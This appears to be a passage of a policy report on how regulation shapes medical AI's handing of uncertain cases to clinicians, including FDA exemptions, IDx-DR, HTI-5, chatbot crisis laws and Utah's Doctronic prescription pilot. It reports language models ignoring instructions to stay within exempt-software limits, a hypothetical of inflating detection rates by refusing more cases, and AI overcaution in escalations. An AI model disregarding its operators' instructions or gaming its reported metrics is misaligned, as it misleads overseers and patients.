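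Suppose FDA review costs a developer $2 million, and adding an alarm would prevent 200 injuries a year, each doing $20,000 of harm. The alarm would prevent $4 million of harm to patients a year. If the developer bears 5% of that harm, the alarm saves it only $200,000 a year, and it needs ten years to recover the cost of the review. Unless hospitals will pay extra for the alarm, the developer does better to leave it out and sell a tool that lists possible diagnoses.

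The FDA has a good reason to treat alarms more strictly. According to its guidance, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, gets worse when people have to act quickly. A false stroke alarm could lead a doctor to give a dangerous drug to someone who doesn't need it. But the agency could penalize escalation less by giving faster review to alarms that only bring a clinician to the patient than to software that recommends the drug.

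Developers have responded to the line between devices and exempt software in different ways. In April 2024, Prenosis obtained the FDA's first authorisation for an AI tool that diagnoses sepsis. By then, hundreds of US hospitals had used a sepsis model from Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software, without FDA authorisation. Language models make the line harder to draw. In 2025, Gary Weissman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Llama-3 readily produced the kind of advice that the FDA regulates, even when instructed to stay within the criteria for exempt software. In an emergency, breaking the criteria may be the lesser failure, because a model that obeyed them would not give the urgent instruction a patient needs.

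Developers could also avoid the escalation tests in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper by designing their products to stay exempt.

### A device that refuses poor images

IDx-DR is the best-documented case of a regulated device that sometimes withholds an answer. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first medical AI the FDA authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal Trial Results Behind the FDA's First Ever Clearance*.

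Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough, and another looks for disease only if they are. If the photographs fail the check, the staff try again, up to three times. If those attempts also fail, they widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. If the photographs are still too poor, the software reports insufficient image quality instead of a diagnosis.

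*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested this procedure at ten US primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients' eyes and scans of the retina's layers. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results.

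The experts completed a grading for 852 patients:

| Software's output | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

The software gave a result for 819 of the 852, or 96.1%. Among those 819, it detected 87% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, a figure adjusted for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through. It also found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff owned shares in the company, but an outside firm held the locked software and the results until the trial ended.

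The accuracy figures leave out the 33 patients for whom the software gave no result, ten of whom had the disease. If the clinic refers all 33 to an eye specialist, the procedure catches 183 of 208 diseased patients, or 88%. If it sends them home, that falls to 173 of 208, or 83%. The safety of withholding a result therefore depends on what the clinic does next, which the trial did not measure because it ended with the software's output.

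Leaving out refusals also lets a developer inflate the detection rate by having the software refuse more patients. Suppose IDx had made its image check stricter and the software had refused another 50 people, including ten of the 25 whose disease it missed. Its reported detection rate would have risen from 87% to 92%, although it would have found the same 173 cases. The share of patients with a result would have fallen from 96% to 90%, so a regulator has to look at both figures. Abràmoff made this point to Medicine Iowa, saying that once nobody oversees the diagnosis, "imageability becomes very important."

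### Did the FDA's review produce the refusal?

The image check existed long before the FDA's decision. Abràmoff, Meindert Niemeijer and Bram van Ginneken published a method for checking the quality of retinal photographs in 2006, and IDx-DR went on sale in Europe in 2013. The check also meets an obvious clinical need, because staff with four hours' training will take some bad photographs and patients with cataracts are hard to photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues listed immediate feedback on image quality among the requirements for safe use in primary care. A company selling to such clinics would probably have built the check under any rules.

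The FDA's influence is clearer in how the company tested the product. The agency advised on the trial's endpoints, statistics and design. The company had to test the whole procedure with ordinary clinic staff, which gave worse results than testing the software on good photographs. The product detected 87% of disease in the trial, while an almost identical version had detected 97% in a laboratory dataset. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set conditions for later products of the same type, including training in how to take good photographs and warnings about what can reduce their quality. So clinical need seems to have produced the feature, while regulation made the company measure how well the product worked with it and made competitors deal with the same problem.

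This is encouraging for premarket review, but it covers only an easy form of deferral. IDx-DR gives no diagnosis when a photograph is poor, and a developer can define a poor photograph without knowing whether the diagnosis is right. The 25 patients whose disease it missed all had photographs that passed the check. For them, the software could only report a positive or negative result at a preset threshold, not mark a case as borderline. The trial doesn't show that the FDA's review would have led a company to add a borderline option.

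### The disclosure rule and its repeal

From December 28, 2026, developers of certified health-record software will no longer have to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool or manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies this software, removed these requirements in HTI-5, a rule it finalised on October 26.

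The office had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*) but removed only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It kept its plan for the AI disclosures, even though a large majority of the public comments opposed it. Writing to the office about the plan in February, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

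The office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. It expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lower barriers will increase competition and give healthcare providers more choice.

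If few clinicians read the disclosures, they can't have done much to help doctors judge individual cases. If the disclosures affected design, it was more likely through hospital purchasing committees, because a vendor that had to show a committee its validation results had a reason to improve them. The duty to manage risks was even more likely to change products, since developers had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this duty included federal checks on whether developers monitored their models for drift. Nobody has published a comparison of tools before and after the duties began in January 2025, and the duties will have lasted less than two years.

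The repeal will help show how much the rule mattered. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, so nearly all of them have been able to ask for these facts. If vendors keep publishing them after December 28, buyers probably wanted them anyway. If vendors stop, the rule was making them disclose information that the market did not. To compare, researchers would have to save copies of the current disclosures before vendors take them down.

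The FDA's exemption may preserve some of this information. To satisfy the fourth criterion, a developer needs to describe its tool's purpose, data and validation to the doctors who use it. The descriptions overlap heavily with the 31 facts, but the FDA does not check the descriptions before sale. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update, but only buyers with enough bargaining power can do that.

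### Audits

Audits can reveal problems that disclosures leave out, and one of the best-known audits of a medical AI tool was voluntary. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use.

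This supports the view that concern for their reputation can lead developers to change their products, since no law required either the test or the change. But the model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before anyone published such a test. The test also required a hospital with its own researchers who were willing to embarrass a supplier.

Most hospitals do some testing, though often not much. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local patients, and 44% had checked for bias. A single check of average accuracy would be enough to put a hospital in the 61%, but it would reveal very little about how well a model hands uncertain cases over to clinicians. Third-party testing is less developed. In 2023 a group that included FDA officials proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical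 AI, but no federal rule requires developers to use such a laboratory.

Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI from six contractors to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in six states. The AI can recommend refusal, but the pilot's rules require a human clinician to make the final decision on every potential refusal. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

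The companies are paid partly from the savings on refused treatment, which gives them a reason to approve too little, and the mandatory handover partly corrects for this. The rule works partly because it is one-sided. The software must hand over every decision that could hurt the patient, so nobody has to guess which cases are doubtful. Such a rule suits yes-or-no decisions where one answer is clearly more dangerous, but it suits diagnosis less well because both treating and not treating can do harm.

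In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over late decisions, refusals that appeared to be wrong, and an online portal that wasn't ready. Medicare did not tell the public, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. An unpublished audit may still make a company fix its product, but other buyers can't use the results to choose between companies.

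### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

Two US states go further and legally require a form of escalation for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Since November 5, 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

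California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. A company must maintain a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol on its website. Users injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Under both laws, showing a hotline number costs a company less than doing nothing. Neither law requires the company to connect the user to a person, so the user reaches one only by calling. The laws also don't set a maximum rate of missed cases.

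If courts counted every missed suicidal user as a violation, the California law could lead to far too many referrals. The developer's threshold, defined earlier, is the cost of a referral divided by the developer's share of the harm. Suppose one in 1,000 users who see an unnecessary hotline notice leaves the app, and each departure costs the company $10 in revenue, so the average notice costs one cent. With a $1,000 penalty for each missed user, the company saves money by showing the notice whenever the chance that a user is suicidal exceeds one in 100,000. It would show the notice to almost everyone who mentions feeling low, and users might learn to ignore it. Courts may well require only that the company maintained a reasonable protocol, but then the law would put much less pressure on companies to make the protocol accurate.

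The independent test of ChatGPT Health described earlier took place in early 2026, when both laws were in force, and the crisis banner still failed to appear for most vignettes about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health may not count as a companion chatbot because its purpose is to answer health questions, although California's definition is broad enough to cover many general chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If the law did cover it, a company could have a protocol and still miss most of the cases. Otherwise, companies had weaker legal duties towards suicidal users of a health chatbot than towards those of a companion chatbot.

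Companies became more cautious around the time of these laws. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. That month Character.AI announced it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. Both companies were also facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, and federal regulators had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots. The laws may have contributed to these changes, but the timing fits the lawsuits at least as well.

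Better evidence will take time. Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state won't be able to tell from a count of referrals how many people needed one and didn't get it. It could learn much more by testing the chatbots unannounced, and it could publish the rates of missed and unnecessary referrals.

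### Europe's device law and the AI Act

European rules come closer to requiring handover as part of a product's design. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. For a symptom chatbot, sending a user with dangerous symptoms to hospital is a design or protective measure, while a notice to consult a doctor is a warning. A notified body could therefore ask why a manufacturer relied on the notice alone.

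Some European products hand over cases by design. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on a chest X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that the image is normal. Radiologists read the rest. This design makes certification easier, because the company can concentrate on proving that the software rarely reports an abnormal scan as normal. Radiologists would also be most likely to accept this design, so certification may not have been the reason for it. With IDx-DR, too, regulation and clinical demand favored the same design.

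The EU's AI Act would add duties for *high-risk* AI, which includes medical software that needs certification by a notified body. Three articles bear on uncertainty and handover:

- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may be unsafe.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, recognise automation bias, and override or stop the system.
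- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must declare in the instructions.

None of these rules expressly requires a system to estimate its uncertainty about each case or pass uncertain cases to a person. A manufacturer could satisfy much of Articles 13 and 15 with documentation. In the example of 1,000 patients, it could truthfully declare that 99.1% of patients get the right decision with the careless 6% threshold, which looks almost as good as the 99.4% with the careful one.

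Article 14 could require more, depending on how notified bodies interpret it. Human oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. A doctor monitoring software that treats thousands of patients can't oversee it effectively unless it flags the cases that need attention. On this reading, a system that acts alone would have to hand over doubtful cases to comply. But a manufacturer could argue that a dashboard and a stop button are enough, and the article does not rule this out.

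These duties don't yet apply, so they have had little time to change products. They were due to take effect for medical devices in August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may prepare earlier, since redesigning and recertifying a device takes years. They also have a reason beyond fines to comply with the Act, because under the new Product Liability Directive a court can presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule.

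Many manufacturers may still prefer to wait before redesigning their products. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where most of the Act's requirements would apply to them only through later rules made under device law. If that proposal survives the current revision of the device rules, Articles 13 to 15 might never apply directly to medical AI, and a manufacturer that redesigns its product around them now could be preparing for the wrong rules.

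## What Utah's prescription pilot shows about required escalation

European manufacturers are still waiting to learn whether the AI Act will apply to them, but Utah already requires one company's AI to escalate some cases. Since January 2026, the state has let Doctronic's AI process prescription renewals on condition that it sends some requests to a doctor. Utah has published how often the AI did so and how often doctors agreed. These figures help test the objection that mandatory caution would needlessly send too many patients to doctors.

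### What Utah waived

A Utah resident who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It can then approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs $4 and about 190 medicines are eligible.

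Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of that law against Doctronic's AI and the doctors named as prescribers. The suspension lasts only while Doctronic follows the agreement, including a safety protocol that the company wrote and attached as Schedule B.

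Utah expects telehealth providers to make appropriate referrals. Under one clause of the agreement, the AI counts as meeting that duty if it follows the protocol's escalation rules. If Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, it loses its protection. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

### When the AI must hand over

Under part 3B of the protocol, the patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal to one. The AI must escalate by itself in three situations:

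- The case's clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds".
- The AI detects conflicting information.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine.

A more concrete trigger in the protocol is a newer prescription in Surescripts with a different dose or schedule. But the agreement doesn't state the safety thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell whether they are closer to the careful 1.3% or the careless 6% in the earlier example. If the AI can't confirm the patient's identity or the prescription details, it gives the patient a technical support email address instead of referring them to a doctor. That helps prevent fraud, but a patient with a faded label may go without the medicine.

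Part 3C sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | AI's approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

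The protocol calls these measures benchmarks but sets no passing thresholds. It does not state a rate of missed escalations that would keep Doctronic in the first phase or end the pilot. Several measures, such as approval rate and speed, would improve if the AI escalated less.

### Reports and liability

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Doctronic may not hear about much of the harm, because a doctor who later treats a patient for a side effect may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that Doctronic updates the Surescripts record but doesn't alert the patient's primary care doctor to a renewal.

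The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, and Doctronic must cover the state's costs if someone brings a claim against it. Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to both terms in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In the earlier example, where an error does $20,000 of harm, a $200 cap would limit the developer's share to 1%, so low that the developer would save money by referring nobody.

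The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, lists new terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot. If the new terms match the proposal, a regulator will have increased the pressure from lawsuits, and Doctronic's malpractice insurance will have to cover more.

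### Five months of results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. It escalated the other 28% for reasons including the need for new laboratory tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

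Multiplying these percentages gives the outcome for every 100 requests:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more than a renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

By the physicians' standard, the AI under-escalated about 6.5% of all requests and over-escalated 8.7%. Per 100 requests, 25.8 needed more than a renewal, and the AI escalated 19.3 of those, or about 75%. It escalated 28% of requests overall. Escalating that share at random would have caught only 28% of the requests that needed more than a renewal, so Doctronic's system could clearly distinguish them from the rest.

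The needless referrals look tolerable, because the 65.5 routine renewals would also go to a doctor if a doctor had to decide every request, as the American College of Physicians and other groups want until there is better evidence. The quarter that the AI missed is more worrying, because nobody would have stopped those renewals if it had been working alone.

### Three versions of the agreement rate

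The AI and the physicians agreed on about 85% of all requests. An AI that renewed every request would have agreed with the physicians on 74%. Doctronic and the state have quoted much higher figures.

Doctronic publicly reports that at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where its AI recommended one. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information before approving the renewal. If only the remaining 3% count as misses, the AI under-escalated 2.2% of all requests and escalated about 90% of those that needed a doctor.

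But the second physician could only remove objections, because the published process sent that physician only the renewals the first had questioned. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and also objected to 9%. In every 100 renewals, both physicians would have objected to the same three, and each would have objected to six that the other accepted. The miss rate would be 3% if both had to object for a renewal to count as a miss, and 15% if one objection were enough. The first physician's 9% is a fairer estimate than either.

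In April, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state had cited agreement in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably came from a study Doctronic attached to its proposal, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, which did not cover prescription renewals.

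### What the figures cannot show

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They probably knew the AI's answer before giving theirs, since the protocol asks them to review each "AI-generated renewal decision". If so, automation bias could have made them approve renewals they would have questioned if they had seen only the request. In a commentary that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI summarised, Mello criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent review. The state has started one, which answers part of that criticism.

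A physician's request for more information also doesn't mean that a renewal would have hurt the patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". However, physicians were checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

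At the earlier prices, which error costs more depends on how much harm the average miss does. If a needless referral costs $60, over-escalating 8.7% of requests costs about $5.20 per request. Under-escalating 6.5% costs the same if each miss does $80 of harm on average, as it would if one miss in 250 led to a $20,000 injury. If injuries are rarer than that, needless referrals cost more. To measure the injury rate, researchers would have to follow thousands of patients whose renewals no doctor had corrected.

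The pilot had no comparison group either. The state's memorandum notes that in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. If a second physician would also question 9% of ordinary renewals, the AI is no worse than current practice, and could be better because it asks every patient about side effects.

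The sample was also small. If it contained 250 requests, for example, the 75% catch rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%.

All these figures come from ordinary use. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

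### The licensing board's call for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it launched. They also argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

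The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. It also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data on agreement and escalation. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

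The state's answer was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon and that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the program was a doctor.

The state and the company seem to disagree about needless escalation. In its slides, the state says the system generally shows "overcaution, which is good". That view is reasonable early in a trial, but overcaution can harm patients, because someone waiting for a doctor may run out of blood pressure pills. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

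Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious decisions. Doctronic has a financial reason to do so. In its proposal, it priced a video visit with a doctor at $39. If each escalation cost Doctronic that much, escalating 28% of requests would cost an average of $10.92 per request, nearly three times the $4 fee. Even a quick $10 review would add an average of $2.80 per request. The incentive would be weaker, or reversed, if patients paid for the doctor.

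Adjusting the AI's escalation thresholds could reduce needless escalations, but the AI would then miss more patients who need a doctor unless it also got better at identifying them. The agreement doesn't limit how many it can miss. Doctronic needs the state's written approval to amend the protocol, but the protocol doesn't specify the thresholds, so the company could argue that changing them is not an amendment.

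### Rules for particular drugs

The board's objection did lead to more specific rules. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised some of the drugs on the list, and in May the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed requirements for them:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and similar drugs.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician.
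- Patients on those three drugs would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and long-term users would need regular visits.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

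A regulator can test these rules much more easily than "predetermined safety thresholds". An examiner could pose as a patient on apixaban, mention black stools, and see whether the AI escalates. But the rules have the usual weakness of fixed rules, since a healthy patient must see a doctor at 90 days even if the AI estimates that the risk is low.

They also address a problem that better calibration alone would not solve. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys have begun to fail. If the patient doesn't know or doesn't mention it, the AI has no reason to escalate. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need.

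The state considered requiring access to a patient's health record, or a free telehealth visit, before renewal. It instead had Doctronic recommend one or the other and record why patients decline, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The state argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's requirement for laboratory results from patients on chlorthalidone and blood thinners. According to the later slides, Doctronic removed one drug and clarified its process for certain others.

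### Still in the first phase

Doctronic has not yet reached the stage that worried the board. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported on November 4 that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request.

Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the five-month results. The earlier figure probably leaves out requests that never reached a recommendation, for instance because the patient gave up or the drug was not on the list. If so, the 28% escalation rate understates how often patients who asked the AI for a renewal had to go elsewhere.

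The first phase has also grown. The agreement required advance review for the first 250 patients, but Nonalgorithmic describes a limit of 250 requests for each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives. If those are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 requests in advance before the last group leaves the first phase. This change tightens review considerably and makes the results for each type of drug more informative.

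The third phase would be a much weaker check at the current volume. Doctronic has handled fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or under 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most seven a month. If physicians objected to 9% of those, as they did at first, reviewers would find a doubtful renewal about once every two months. The state would need a much larger sample to notice if Doctronic tuned its AI to escalate less.

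### Expansion to other companies

In the commentary summarised by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Mello also warned about accountability and scope creep, in which permission for a narrow task gradually spreads to riskier ones. Utah has since appointed Mello to its healthcare AI advisory group, but has also expanded the program quickly.

In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). Nolla Health's AI can write first prescriptions for acne creams, although the state had forbidden Doctronic's AI to write first prescriptions for any drug. August AI plans to authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor therapy. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state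 also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

Nolla's AI gets less advance checking than Doctronic's. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage in which a physician approves each prescription for 100 patients. The AI then prescribes alone for the next 500 patients while a physician checks its decisions daily, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 patients had no problems, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 250 problem-free patients, the upper limit would be 1.2%.

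That may be acceptable, because a mistake with an acne cream is usually less dangerous than one with a heart drug. Nolla's AI is also limited to preapproved treatments and does not treat severe acne. But if a company with a riskier product asked for the same terms, Mello's worry about scope creep would be well founded.

Nolla's agreement is less clear about accountability than Doctronic's earlier one. Under Doctronic's agreement, any injured person's legal remedies stay the same. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, preserves the remedies that people who are "physically harmed" have under laws it doesn't waive, except in matters "related to the relief granted". Nolla's lawyers could use that exception to resist a claim.

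Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah published on November 24. AI that acts before a clinician's review could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls the AI, including its developer, could be sued as a health care provider. Checking a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as "meaningful review" under the draft, although the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot rely on those checks.

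### Where the caution came from

The pilot shows that a state can require escalation without sending most patients to a doctor. It is much weaker evidence that Doctronic would have been careless without the requirement. The company wrote the original escalation rules, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it left injectable drugs off the list for safety. That may have been ordinary prudence, concern for its reputation, or a way to win the state's approval, and the pilot does not show which. Comparing the pilot with Doctronic's general health chatbot, which the agreement does not cover, might help.

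The pilot offers little support for relying on markets alone. Doctronic needed the state's permission, so its conduct does not show what buyers would have demanded. The state had to press for the drug-specific rules and the removal of the malpractice disclaimer. The $4 fee also gives the company a reason to escalate less.

The pilot most closely resembles licensing, since the AI starts under supervision, earns more independence and can lose its permission. The state's slides include a "digital residency" as one long-term model, in which the FDA evaluates training and the state monitors practice. But a licence normally depends on a pass mark and an independent examiner, and the pilot still has no pass mark and began without an independent examiner.

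Utah could set conditions because prescribing without a licence is illegal, which made an exemption valuable to Doctronic. Utah has much less to offer the makers of chatbots that only give health advice, because they already operate without asking for permission.

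## Whether clinicians act on the cases and warnings AI passes to them

A rule like Utah's, which requires AI to send some cases to a doctor, works only if the doctor does something useful with them. If clinicians dismiss the AI's warnings, copy its mistakes or never learn that its output was uncertain, a stricter rule will add work without protecting patients. Researchers have found evidence of all three problems.

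### Warnings that clinicians override

Hospital software has long warned clinicians about risky prescriptions. Clinicians who get too many warnings start dismissing them by habit, a problem called *alert fatigue*. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that Phansalkar and colleagues found clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. The review also describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. On later inspection, 92% of the alerts were clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system.

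Even a well-chosen referral threshold can produce this many false alarms. In the example of 1,000 patients, the best threshold flags 200 answers, of which 94% are correct, so a doctor who checks them carefully will nearly always find nothing wrong.

Suppose that the AI shows its answer with each flag, and that the answer stands if the doctor ignores the flag. If doctors act on all 200 flags from the stricter threshold, the total cost is $132,000. If they act on a random 13%, it is about $296,000, not much less than the $320,000 cost of letting the AI decide everything. The 6% threshold flags only 50 patients and costs $183,000 if doctors act on every flag. Compared with that, the stricter threshold is better only if doctors act on at least 73% of its flags. A law that lowered the threshold could leave patients worse off if the extra flags made doctors stop reading flags.

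Override rates somewhat exaggerate the problem of clinicians ignoring alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those are sensible responses if the clinicians follow through.

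How the software presents a warning also strongly affects whether clinicians act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two designs in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days and selected the 8% of visits where the risk was at least 2%. In a random half of these visits, a pop-up interrupted the clinician, while in the rest the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with only the panel.

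A law that only required software to display a warning would allow the design that clinicians almost always ignored. Penda Health's red warnings, which clinicians must read before going on, are more like the pop-up. But a pop-up may work partly because it is rare, and a hospital with 20 AI tools could not let all of them interrupt clinicians. The trial can't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the following 30 days.

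### When clinicians follow wrong advice

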